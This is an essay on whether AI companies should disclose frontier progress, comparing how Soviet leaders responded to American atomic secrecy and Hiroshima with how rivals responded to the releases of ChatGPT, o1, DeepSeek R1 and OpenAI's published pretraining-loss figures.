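Disclosure can alarm rivals too. In the example of the crash programme, a follower that learns it really is a year behind launches one because the leader was honest. Regular disclosure would at least have told the follower while the lead was smaller. If it heard about the leader's progress every three months, it could respond in steps instead of reacting to a whole year's progress at once. That is an improvement only if the follower would eventually have found out anyway. If the leader could keep the secret until it had finished, the follower would find out too late to start racing.

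Kokotajlo once hoped for a similar outcome, because he thought the best way to stop bad people from using AGI to seize power was for good people to build it first. He now thinks the situation would be chaotic enough to tempt even good people to abuse their power. For example, leaders who had made reckless decisions might hold on to power for fear of being put on trial. So secrecy that lasts until the end might prevent a panic among rivals but still leave a few people in control of everyone else.

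A more immediate drawback of releasing the best models is that it helps rivals catch up. The AI Futures Project responds that companies might block the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do, and Patel suggests something similar. Such filters could make a model less useful to competitors as a research assistant, but they probably wouldn't stop distillation, which can work from answers to ordinary questions.

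METR accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. It asks companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and how they decide to train larger models, but not to share everything. Kokotajlo favours a similar compromise, in which the public would know what the latest systems can do and outside scientists could study them under monitoring, but terrorists would not have the weights. This would remove much of the guesswork about capability levels and give governments information they could respond to.

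However, it would leave rivals without an equal research tool. The AI Futures Project also suspects that giving access only to selected partners loses most of the benefit of a public release, partly because wide use shows what a model can do. A company could meet many of Kokotajlo's objections while keeping its best model off the market, but that would not satisfy Patel or Brinton, who want the public to be able to use the models that do the company's research.

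## What the first atomic bombs told the Soviet Union

The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later, Stalin made a Soviet bomb his country's highest priority, and on 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested one. Before Hiroshima, though, Soviet physicists already thought a bomb was possible, spies had been sending Moscow reports about one since 1941, and a small Soviet project was under way. This section traces what Moscow knew at each stage and how much it was doing about it, to help judge what Hiroshima added.

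### The missing papers

German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, at the end of 1938. Physicists in several countries soon saw that it might lead to a bomb, and at first they published what they found. In 1941 two Soviet physicists, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, used a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, to calculate that a bomb might need only 10 kilograms of the right material. Peierls and a colleague built on the same paper in the memorandum that led to the British bomb project. The historian David Holloway recounts this in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

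The German invasion of June 1941 stopped most Soviet research on fission. By then, Western physicists were holding back their own papers. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart) describes how a small group first tried to arrange this in the spring of 1939. American physicists withheld their work voluntarily, and the journal Physical Review did not publish it until 1946, according to APS News (2024). The gap was easy to see. Time reported that Physical Review had so little non-secret research to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

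Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, could find no new American, British or German results on fission after the autumn of 1941, and he concluded that those countries were working on a bomb in secret. According to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), a history written for the US Air Force Academy, Flerov wrote to leading physicists and officials, who practically ignored him, and then to Stalin in mid-1942. An intelligence officer, Leonid Kvasnikov, independently drew the same conclusion from the journals and asked Soviet spies abroad to find out more.

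The silence was only weak evidence of an American bomb project, because many physicists had gone into radar and other war work and would have stopped publishing anyway. Suppose Flerov had initially thought such a project 20% likely. If a project was certain to stop publication in the field, and the war alone had a 40% chance of doing so, the silence should have raised his estimate to about 38%. In the earlier example of companies that always announce their successes, a rival took silence as a sign of failure. Flerov drew the opposite conclusion because a whole field had gone quiet at once, which one group's failure couldn't explain.

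Shamberg says Flerov's letter did not decide the matter, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Moscow had better evidence from its spies.

### A small project with excellent spies

In July 1941 a committee of British physicists reported to their government that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and would take two or three years to make. A copy of the report reached Moscow by October. It almost certainly came from John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviet Union, according to a passage by Holloway quoted in The New York Review of Books.

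The Soviet government did nothing with the intelligence at first, because the German army was advancing on Moscow and a weapon that was years away couldn't help. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, also suspected that the material was too good to be true. According to Shamberg, Stalin dismissed the early reports as a trick to divert scarce resources from the war.

More reports, including some about German work, gradually overcame this distrust. On 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research. The Soviet State Defense Committee's Decree No. 2352 (1942) set a deadline of 1 April 1943 for a report on whether a bomb was possible. A further decree of 11 February 1943 established the project, and Igor Kurchatov, a 40-year-old physicist, took charge of its new laboratory in Moscow.

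Kurchatov first saw the British report in the autumn of 1942. He judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. So nearly three years before Hiroshima, the Soviet Union's leading expert already knew that a bomb could probably be built.

The Soviet project remained short of money and people. In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees, including 25 scientists. In a letter to Beria on 29 September 1944, Kurchatov (1944) described work abroad on a scale never before seen in the history of science, and called the Soviet situation "completely unsatisfactory". Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. The American Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 at its peak, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

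Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets much more than proof that a bomb would work. In 1944 Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where American and British scientists were designing the bombs. He told Moscow that plutonium, the artificial metal the Americans were making in reactors, tended to split by itself, which made a bomb harder to design. Soviet scientists had no samples from which to learn this. He also described the design that got around the problem, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. A detailed plan of that bomb reached Beria in October 1945, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

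Kurchatov and Khariton copied the American bomb design. Khariton later told the historian David Holloway that they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, and he became known for brilliant scientific intuition. Holloway points out in the Cold War International History Project Bulletin (1994) that this apparent intuition came from detailed knowledge of what the Americans were doing.

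Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built the bomb without the stolen documents, though more slowly, and in *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that spies built it. Even with the plans, technical problems forced Soviet engineers to shut down their first plutonium-producing reactor for a year, and Kurchatov missed his original target of 1947 by two years.

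### What Hiroshima changed

On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam conference near Berlin, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not say it was an atomic bomb. Witnesses disagree about Stalin's reply. Truman remembered him saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan, the British foreign secretary remembered a thank-you, and Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod.

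Stalin already knew about the American project. Soviet agents had reported that the first test would take place around 10 July, with an expected force equal to 5,000 tons of conventional explosive (5 kilotons). The test took place on 16 July and was about four times as powerful as expected. Three members of the Soviet delegation later recalled Stalin saying at Potsdam that the Soviet project would have to go faster. But he did not change his plans for attacking Japan, and Holloway has seen no document showing that he knew the Americans were about to use the bomb there.

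After Hiroshima, Stalin brought forward his attack on Japan by two days. On 20 August he signed the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) edict, which put a Special Committee under Beria in charge of all atomic work, from searching for uranium to producing a bomb. Other agencies could not interfere or even ask about the work. Stalin also told Beria to organise more foreign spying on the uranium industry and atomic bombs. A visible success can therefore lead a rival to put more effort into theft as well as research.

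The Soviet Union had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war when Stalin told Kurchatov, in January 1946, to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the bomb project in some way, including about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany.

The end of the war could explain some of this growth, since it freed workers and factories. But when Germany surrendered in May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin that month for only a modest expansion, including about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. They may have asked for what they thought they could get, but the huge expansion came after Hiroshima, three months later. According to the publisher's summary of *Stalin and the Bomb* (Holloway, 1994), Stalin likewise launched the crash programme only after Hiroshima had shown that the bomb could be built.

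That was hardly news to Kurchatov. But Beria and Stalin could not check the physics themselves and distrusted both their spies and their scientists, so a destroyed city was much better evidence to them than a physicist's report. When Kurchatov started an experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure it was working. In 1949 Beria asked a physicist who had attended an American test in 1946 whether the Soviet explosion looked the same.

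Hiroshima also made the bomb more important to Soviet leaders, because Stalin expected the Americans to use their monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. The bombing raised the leaders' estimate of the chance that a bomb would work, but the evidence suggests that it did more to increase their fear of being without one. Nobody can separate the two effects precisely, because both came on the same day.

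German physicists had less information than the Soviets and learned more from the news. Britain was holding ten of them at a country house with hidden microphones when the BBC reported the bombing. Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe it was an atomic bomb. Later that evening the group accepted the news and began discussing how much material such a bomb would need, and about a week later Heisenberg gave them a largely correct explanation. Some historians think he had already understood more and had hidden it. If they are wrong, this is a clearer case of a demonstration effect than Stalin's, because the Germans had received no stolen reports.

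### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Truman approved the release himself. The Smyth Report described the laboratories, the basic physics and the methods that had succeeded in producing bomb material.

Scientists wanted an official account of the project so that citizens would know enough to debate the new weapon. Military officials had a different reason, as Smyth later explained in an article for the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. So many people had worked on the project that complete secrecy was impossible, and an official account would limit what anyone else could release.

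General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried more about protecting technical details than the big picture, which he thought anyone could soon learn from newspapers. Critics at the time thought he had this backwards, because a rival that knows which routes work can discover the details as it goes. The Soviets quickly translated the report. According to Restricted Data, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein, the translators paid close attention to changes between editions. The first edition included a sentence about a side effect that nearly stopped the large American reactors. The government removed the sentence from the next edition, but the Russian translation included it word for word. An American physicist who compared the texts in 1948 concluded that Soviet experts had probably noticed everything the Americans hoped they would miss.

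The critics were right in general about what helps a rival, but the report probably told Kurchatov little. He already had better information from spies, and the Soviet Union pursued every route to bomb material anyway. But managers could hand a published book to the project's engineers without revealing a source, which they could not do with stolen papers. A copy also reached a prison camp, where the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read it. He later gave a talk about it to his cellmates.

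### Whether to tell Stalin first

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who advised the American bomb project, was among those who argued in advance about what secrecy would do. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. He wanted their governments to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready to use, and to propose that all countries control it together. They would not have to share technical details at first. Bohr thought their lead would be temporary, but that the danger of an arms race would be permanent. He also thought an early approach would seem like a sign of trust, while a late one might seem like a threat.

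Churchill was hostile. In September 1944 he and Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret and ordered inquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing, especially to the Russians.

The Franck Report, written in June 1945 by seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, argued that other countries knew the basic science and would catch up within a few years, whatever the Americans kept secret. The scientists expected a serious race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration unless there was an agreement to prevent it. If an agreement seemed possible, they wanted to show the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island before using it in war. But if a race was inevitable, they thought it better to delay revealing the bomb, so that other countries would join the race reluctantly, relying on guesswork and without knowing for certain that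 the weapon worked.

Supporters of secrecy had practical reasons too. They feared that Stalin, if approached early about the bomb, would ask for the details. James Byrnes, who became Truman's secretary of state, thought the US could use the bomb to pressure Moscow. Groves believed the West could control the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that the West held about 90% of the supply of uranium and thorium, another possible fuel.

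The advisory committee on which Byrnes sat recommended telling Stalin that the United States was building the bomb and knew the Soviet Union was working on one. Truman's vague remark at Potsdam fell well short of that. The secret that Byrnes and Groves wanted to protect was already partly gone, because Stalin had many of the details. They were also wrong about uranium, since Soviet prospectors found plenty once Stalin made it a priority.

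Holloway began his research sympathetic to Bohr but came to think that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans told him. Stalin might even have taken an early approach as a threat. Holloway still thinks that following the committee's advice would have been better, since it might have reduced the distrust that followed. Between Hiroshima and June 1946, the two governments discussed the bomb only to arrange talks at the United Nations.

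### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union had exaggerated its progress before it had a bomb, but it kept its first test, in August 1949, secret. On 3 September an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive dust, and scientists traced it to an atomic explosion. Truman announced the news on 23 September. The Soviet news agency replied that people had probably noticed large construction blasts, and falsely claimed that the country had possessed atomic weapons since 1947.

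The Soviet test shocked Washington mainly because the Americans had expected it later. In July 1949 the CIA had judged mid-1953 the most likely date. According to the foreword to Shamberg's history, American policy had been based on the assumption that the Soviets were about a decade away, and the surprise helped prompt a major review. Yet the bomb was two years behind the Soviet project's own schedule. Most of the strategic surprise came from four years of hidden progress, and Moscow's silence after the test added only a few weeks of secrecy.

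The Soviet atomic test led to a new stage of the race, over the hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse light atoms, and it can be hundreds of times more powerful. American scientists had discussed building one since 1942, but the Soviet test made the question urgent. In October 1949 the scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme, partly because such a weapon could destroy whole populations. On 31 January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead. By the usual account, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he replied that he had no choice.

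Truman announced the decision publicly, and Beria's reaction is probably the best evidence that an announcement can speed up a rival. Soviet scientists had been studying the hydrogen bomb since 1948, with help from Fuchs's reports. In the summer of 1949 they concluded that it was probably possible and recommended going ahead. Beria was busy with the first atomic test, and five months after it he had still done nothing. When Truman's announcement appeared in the newspapers, he immediately asked for draft decrees, which Stalin signed in late February. In his covering letter, Beria wrote that the bomb would be difficult and expensive but that the Soviet Union needed one because the Americans would have one.

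The Americans had no working design for a hydrogen bomb when Truman made his announcement, and the one their scientists favoured later proved to be a dead end. Soviet scientists could therefore hardly have learned from the announcement that such a bomb was feasible, and its effect must have come almost entirely from alarm. Beria might have returned to the subject eventually, but the timing and his letter make it hard to believe that the announcement made no difference.

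### The proposal to postpone the 1952 test

By 1952 American scientists had a better design and planned to test it on 1 November. A panel of State Department advisers proposed postponing the test. Oppenheimer chaired the panel, and its members included the engineer Vannevar Bush, who had helped launch the wartime bomb project.

The panel thought a successful test would almost certainly encourage the Soviets to work harder, even if their effort was already large, because they would learn that such a device was possible and that the Americans could make one. Their scientists might also learn something about the device from the test itself. The panel saw a chance for both countries to agree never to test such a weapon. Neither would need inspectors on the other's territory, because the explosion would be so large that it could be detected from a distance. The United States also had a large stock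 of ordinary atomic bombs, which would limit the harm from waiting. The test was due three days before a presidential election, so the next president would have to deal with the results of a decision he had not made.

The government rejected the proposal, and the test went ahead with a force of about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Soviet documents released since then support the panel's concern only in part. Holloway says Soviet leaders did not know how powerful the 1952 test was and were not sure it was a hydrogen bomb. In August 1953 they tested a weapon of about 400 kilotons, based on an idea of Andrei Sakharov's that could not be scaled up indefinitely. The American tests in the spring of 1954, including one of about 15 megatons, seem to have mattered more. By then Soviet aircraft were collecting fallout, and the Soviets could tell that the explosions came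 from hydrogen bombs.

Soviet scientists do not seem to have worked out the design from the fallout of American tests. But in November 1955, shortly before they tested their own version, the project's leaders wrote that they didn't know whether the Americans had found the same principle, though they thought so because their explosions were so powerful. Holloway thinks the Soviet scientists found the design themselves, though competition with the Americans influenced them. So postponing the 1952 American test alone would probably not have slowed them much. An agreement not to test at all might have done more, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted one.

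### What carries over to AI

The strongest evidence for hiding a success is how little the Soviet leaders did with what they knew before August 1945. Stalin's spies had found out about the bomb, but for almost four years he gave the Soviet project a tiny share of the country's resources, partly because of the war and partly because he and Beria doubted what they were reading. Kokotajlo argues that hiding AI progress is pointless because a rival government with good spies will find out anyway, but a government may know a secret and still not act on it until it sees public proof. If that is true of AI, a company could slow a rival government somewhat by avoiding dramatic demonstrations, even if it can't keep its secrets.

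However, the Soviet project had far more room to grow in 1945 than the leading AI companies do now. They already spend heavily or are short of chips, so a new demonstration can't multiply their effort several hundred times. Stalin could order hundreds of thousands of people to work on a bomb without convincing anyone else that it was worth the money. An AI company has to persuade investors, who have no spies to tell them about hidden models, so publicity could matter more to its budget than it did to Stalin's.

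Hiroshima was also shocking because the bomb was used on a city and killed tens of thousands of people. An AI model that scores well on tests, or even proves a famous theorem, is unlikely to frighten a government as much. A model that is strikingly good at attacking computer systems comes closer, but it is still a much weaker signal.

A bomb test was hard to hide, and an American plane detected the Soviet one within a week. A company can train and use a powerful model without producing anything that foreign instruments could detect. Concealment could therefore last much longer than it did in 1949, and a rival's estimate could be further off by the time it learned the truth. For the same reason, the 1952 panel's simplest idea, an agreement that each side could verify from a distance, has no obvious equivalent for AI.

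Groves's mistake about uranium shows the risk of relying on a shortage to hold back a rival. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium, and the shortage looked severe because almost nobody had searched for it. Advanced chips are much harder to obtain because making them takes specialised factories and machines, so export controls may work for longer than Groves's monopoly lasted. But any estimate of how long should allow for how much harder a frightened government would try to get chips.

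## What AI releases told competitors

Stalin's government knew a great deal about the American bomb but did little about it until Hiroshima. AI companies may likewise do little about a competitor's model until its release, even if they already know a lot about it. One way to check is to compare what competitors did before and after a big release.

### Claude held back, ChatGPT released

Anthropic had a working chatbot, the first Claude, in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023. If Anthropic could have launched in the summer of 2022, its decision delayed the first hugely popular chatbot by perhaps five months.

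ChatGPT's release taught competitors more about what the public wanted than about what was technically possible. It contained little new technology. OpenAI had finished training the underlying GPT-3.5 series model early in 2022, and developers could already pay to use similar models. The new part was a free website with an easy chat format, and a million people signed up within five days.

Google showed its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but let few outsiders use it, partly because it feared that the model's mistakes would damage its reputation. Three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard, built on LaMDA, and in April it merged its two main AI research groups. In terms of the earlier example of a rival deciding whether to enter, ChatGPT hardly changed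 Google's estimate of its chance of success, but it increased both what Google could gain by entering and what it could lose by staying out.

Chinese developers moved almost as quickly. Baidu, which had been training language models since 2019, announced its chatbot the day after Google did and showed it in March. Alibaba followed in April, and investors backed new companies such as Moonshot AI. The hedge fund High-Flyer set up the AI developer DeepSeek in 2023 but had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT clearly brought launches forward and drew in money, though some of the build-up had already begun.

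Holding Claude back therefore gained a few months at most, and may have gained less because word of it reached OpenAI. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed out a chatbot after hearing rumours that Anthropic was building one. Their account relies on unnamed insiders, and OpenAI might have launched a chatbot that winter anyway.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was hiding a much better model than the one that alarmed Google. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release it until 14 March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report gave the model's test scores but not its size, its training method or the computing power used to train it. Even after seeing what GPT-4 could do, Google took nine months to announce a model with comparable scores, in December 2023, and Anthropic took a year, until March 2024.

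### What o1 gave away

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Rivals matched it much faster than they had matched GPT-4.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported scores on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. GPT-4o, the company's previous model, got 9% of the 2024 problems right on a single attempt. The o1-preview model got 45%, and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, got 74%. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the three models scored 51%, 73% and 77%.

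The announcement also included clues about the method. OpenAI wrote that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. Two charts showed o1's AIME score rising smoothly with computing power, one for the power used in training and one for the power used in answering. For a competitor deciding whether to invest in this approach, the charts were probably more useful than the scores, since they suggested that more computing power would keep improving results. OpenAI also printed several examples of the model's reasoning, and anyone with a subscription could try the model.

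OpenAI did not disclose o1's learning algorithm, training problems, method of scoring answers or size. It also showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw reasoning. Its reasons for hiding the reasoning included wanting to monitor the model's unedited thoughts and "competitive advantage". The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took the latter to mean stopping others from training their own models on the reasoning.

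On 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview came out, DeepSeek (2024) released R1-Lite-Preview on its website and announced that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. The announcement included a chart of scores rising with the length of the reasoning, much like OpenAI's, and the website showed users the reasoning that OpenAI hid. *Reasoning Revealed*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives R1-Lite-Preview a score of 52.5% on the AIME mathematics competition, against 44.6% for o1-preview. DeepSeek's model was behind on graduate-level science, real-world coding and logic puzzles, but ahead on the competitive-programming site Codeforces, with a rating of 1,450 against 1,428. OpenAI's own figure for o1-preview was 1,258, so the ratings depend heavily on who runs the test.

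DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. It published the weights and a detailed paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1:

| Test | o1 (December 2024) | R1 (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces rating, programming | 2,061 | 2,029 |
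| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider, editing code | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA, factual knowledge | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. The two companies may have tested slightly differently, so a gap of a point or less isn't meaningful. R1 had roughly caught up with o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but was weaker on factual knowledge.

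### How R1 worked, and what DeepSeek already had

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from an ordinary language model, using only reinforcement learning. It prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then an answer. A program checked each answer, for example by comparing a number with the correct one or by running code against tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format.

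The learning algorithm, GRPO, has the model try each question several times and compares the attempts. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the model gets a problem right once in four tries. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the correct attempt a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how far each update can change the model.

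R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, close to the 74.4% that OpenAI had reported for o1 in September. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, which was hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 by first training on a few thousand readable examples and then alternating between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers.

DeepSeek's researchers published GRPO in early 2024, months before o1. They also knew of several other approaches, but according to the paper, none had matched o1 at general reasoning. They tried training a second model to judge each step of the reasoning. They also tried searching through many possible continuations, as game-playing programs do. Neither approach worked well enough at scale. A company that already had the algorithm, the base model and the chips could still have been unsure which approach deserved the effort, and o1 pointed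 to large-scale reinforcement learning.

However, 69 days is very little time to start and finish such a project, so DeepSeek had probably begun before September. In that case, DeepSeek did not get the idea from o1, but o1's release gave the project a target and may have brought it more resources.

DeepSeek matched o1 faster than Google and Anthropic had matched GPT-4, partly because it needed less new computing power to do so. A rival to GPT-4 needed a huge new training run, whereas the R1 paper describes the later stages of training, which produced the reasoning, as needing little computing power compared with the first. Seeing a rival's success helps a company much more when it mainly lacks knowledge than when it lacks chips.

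One of DeepSeek's experiments shows that OpenAI had reason to hide o1's reasoning. DeepSeek trained a medium-sized model, with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. A model of the same size and family trained on R1's reasoning scored 72.6%. Training on a stronger model's reasoning therefore helped more than a long and expensive run of reinforcement learning. Shortly after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. R1-Zero, though, got most of the way to o1's performance without any supervised examples of reasoning.

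DeepSeek's paper ended most of the advantage OpenAI had gained by hiding its method. It publicly described the method and the failed attempts, and the release later alarmed investors and officials. Keeping a method secret doesn't stop a rival from rediscovering and publishing it.

Other companies made uneven use of what they learned. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the top model on its capabilities index at the end of March 2025, six and a half months after o1-preview, before OpenAI's o3 overtook it in April. Anthropic seems to have been slower, although it had more money than DeepSeek and access to the method DeepSeek had published. In the running forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in late 2026 that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up might simply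 have been large-scale reinforcement learning arriving late, though the more popular explanation is that AI coding tools began to speed up its research. If nostalgebraist is right, a top company took about a year to get the full benefit of a published method.

### What OpenAI thought its rivals knew

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has given an account of why OpenAI released o1, based on a source he considered credible but did not name. According to the source, OpenAI had held back the improvements behind o1 for some time, and its employees thought other leading companies had already worked out something similar. The source said those companies were substantially behind, and the release helped them far more than OpenAI expected. Greenblatt thought something like this had happened once more, at either OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

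This is one person's report of what an anonymous source said, and it doesn't specify who the "employees" were. A reader asked whether Greenblatt meant the chief executive and the board, whose beliefs would have mattered most for the decision.

The timing fits the idea that competitors learned from the release of o1-preview. Journalists had written about OpenAI's secret reasoning research since November 2023, first under the name Q* and later as Strawberry. In the ten months between the first reports and o1-preview, no competitor released anything comparable. DeepSeek released a comparable model 69 days after o1-preview.

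Another reader asked what competitors could have learned from the release that they didn't already know from the rumours. Greenblatt answered that the release gave away a few useful clues, many of which people got by using the model rather than reading the announcement. Greenblatt also said that competitors hadn't been very motivated to copy the work until then, because they weren't sure how important it was or how good the results were. Something very similar happened in Moscow before Hiroshima.

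Those who favour hiding the best models can point out that secrecy slowed rivals for months, despite the leaks, until the day of the release. Their opponents can point out that OpenAI released o1 partly because it misjudged competitors whose progress it couldn't see.

Suppose rivals can copy a model four months after its release. If OpenAI thinks they are six months away from building one themselves, it will expect a release to speed them up by only two months. If they are really eighteen months away, the release speeds them up by fourteen. Because competitors are hiding their progress too, a company can reasonably decide that a release will help them little and be wrong by a factor of seven.

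If every company had published its test scores, OpenAI might have realized its mistake. It might still have made the same decision, since a company that learns it is far ahead has a commercial reason to sell what nobody else has. A general rule against releasing such models would have protected the lead whatever OpenAI believed, but OpenAI would still have thought the race was closer than it was. Greenblatt's source is unconfirmed, but even if his account is only partly right, it suggests that companies rush partly because they don't know each other's capability levels.

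### Results announced without a model

OpenAI has also published results from models it was not selling. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI Frontiers reported that customers would have to wait months for the model.

R1-Zero learned from problems with answers that a program could check. Olympiad problems require written proofs, which are much harder to check automatically. OpenAI's researchers said their olympiad model was a general one, not built for mathematics, and had used no outside tools. A competitor could conclude from this that reinforcement learning might also work where no simple check exists, but it couldn't learn how OpenAI had done it. It also couldn't question the model, which Greenblatt thought was how competitors got many of their clues about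 o1.

Google DeepMind announced the same score with its own model two days after OpenAI did, so it must have built the model before OpenAI's announcement. That November, DeepSeek published a model with a gold-level score on the same problems, but by then either company's result could have encouraged DeepSeek.

OpenAI's disclosure in November 2026 was more unusual because it concerned pretraining rather than a finished product. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of how well its models do this. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify the disclosure.

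The measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct token in a long text. A lower loss means the model predicted the text better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a model that reads "I really like" and assigns some probability to the next word being "chocolate". OpenAI measured 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

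According to the overfeed.news summary *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. That probability rises to 40% at a loss of 0.91, 47% at 0.76, and 50% at 0.70.

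*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the old rate and about six months at the new one. A competitor could use the same figures to guess when OpenAI would reach its next threshold. If the faster rate lasted, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about four and a half months.

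A competitor could also see where OpenAI's earlier progress had come from. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. OpenAI's gains in between must have come mostly from later training, including the reinforcement learning behind o1. Pretraining was improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards. That was useful news for any company or investor who thought pretraining had stopped producing gains.

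The figures are harder to use for comparing models from different companies. Competitors can't run their own models on OpenAI's private code, and companies divide text into tokens differently, so the same loss can mean different things. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample was small. Raschka wanted to see the loss plotted against training compute, which OpenAI didn't publish. Without it, a rival can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

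Some competitors may have known most of this already. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the jump matches public information. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and one of its founders had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this view, METR's steep line reflects OpenAI catching up on delayed work rather than a lasting increase in speed. That explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the four-and-a-half-month forecast is too optimistic.

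Loss also does not reflect anything done after pretraining. METR's researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, which might explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while broader capability measures did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed research note.

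The only clear response from a rival so far has been more disclosure. On 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), writing that he was "responding in kind". Nothing public yet shows whether either company also changed its spending or training plans, and two weeks is too short to tell.

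### Few cases and no comparison group

OpenAI made all the releases and announcements that seem to have influenced competitors, except DeepSeek's. The cases are few and differ in too many ways to support a general rule. ChatGPT was free and easy to use, o1 came with hints about its method, and nobody outside OpenAI could try the olympiad model.

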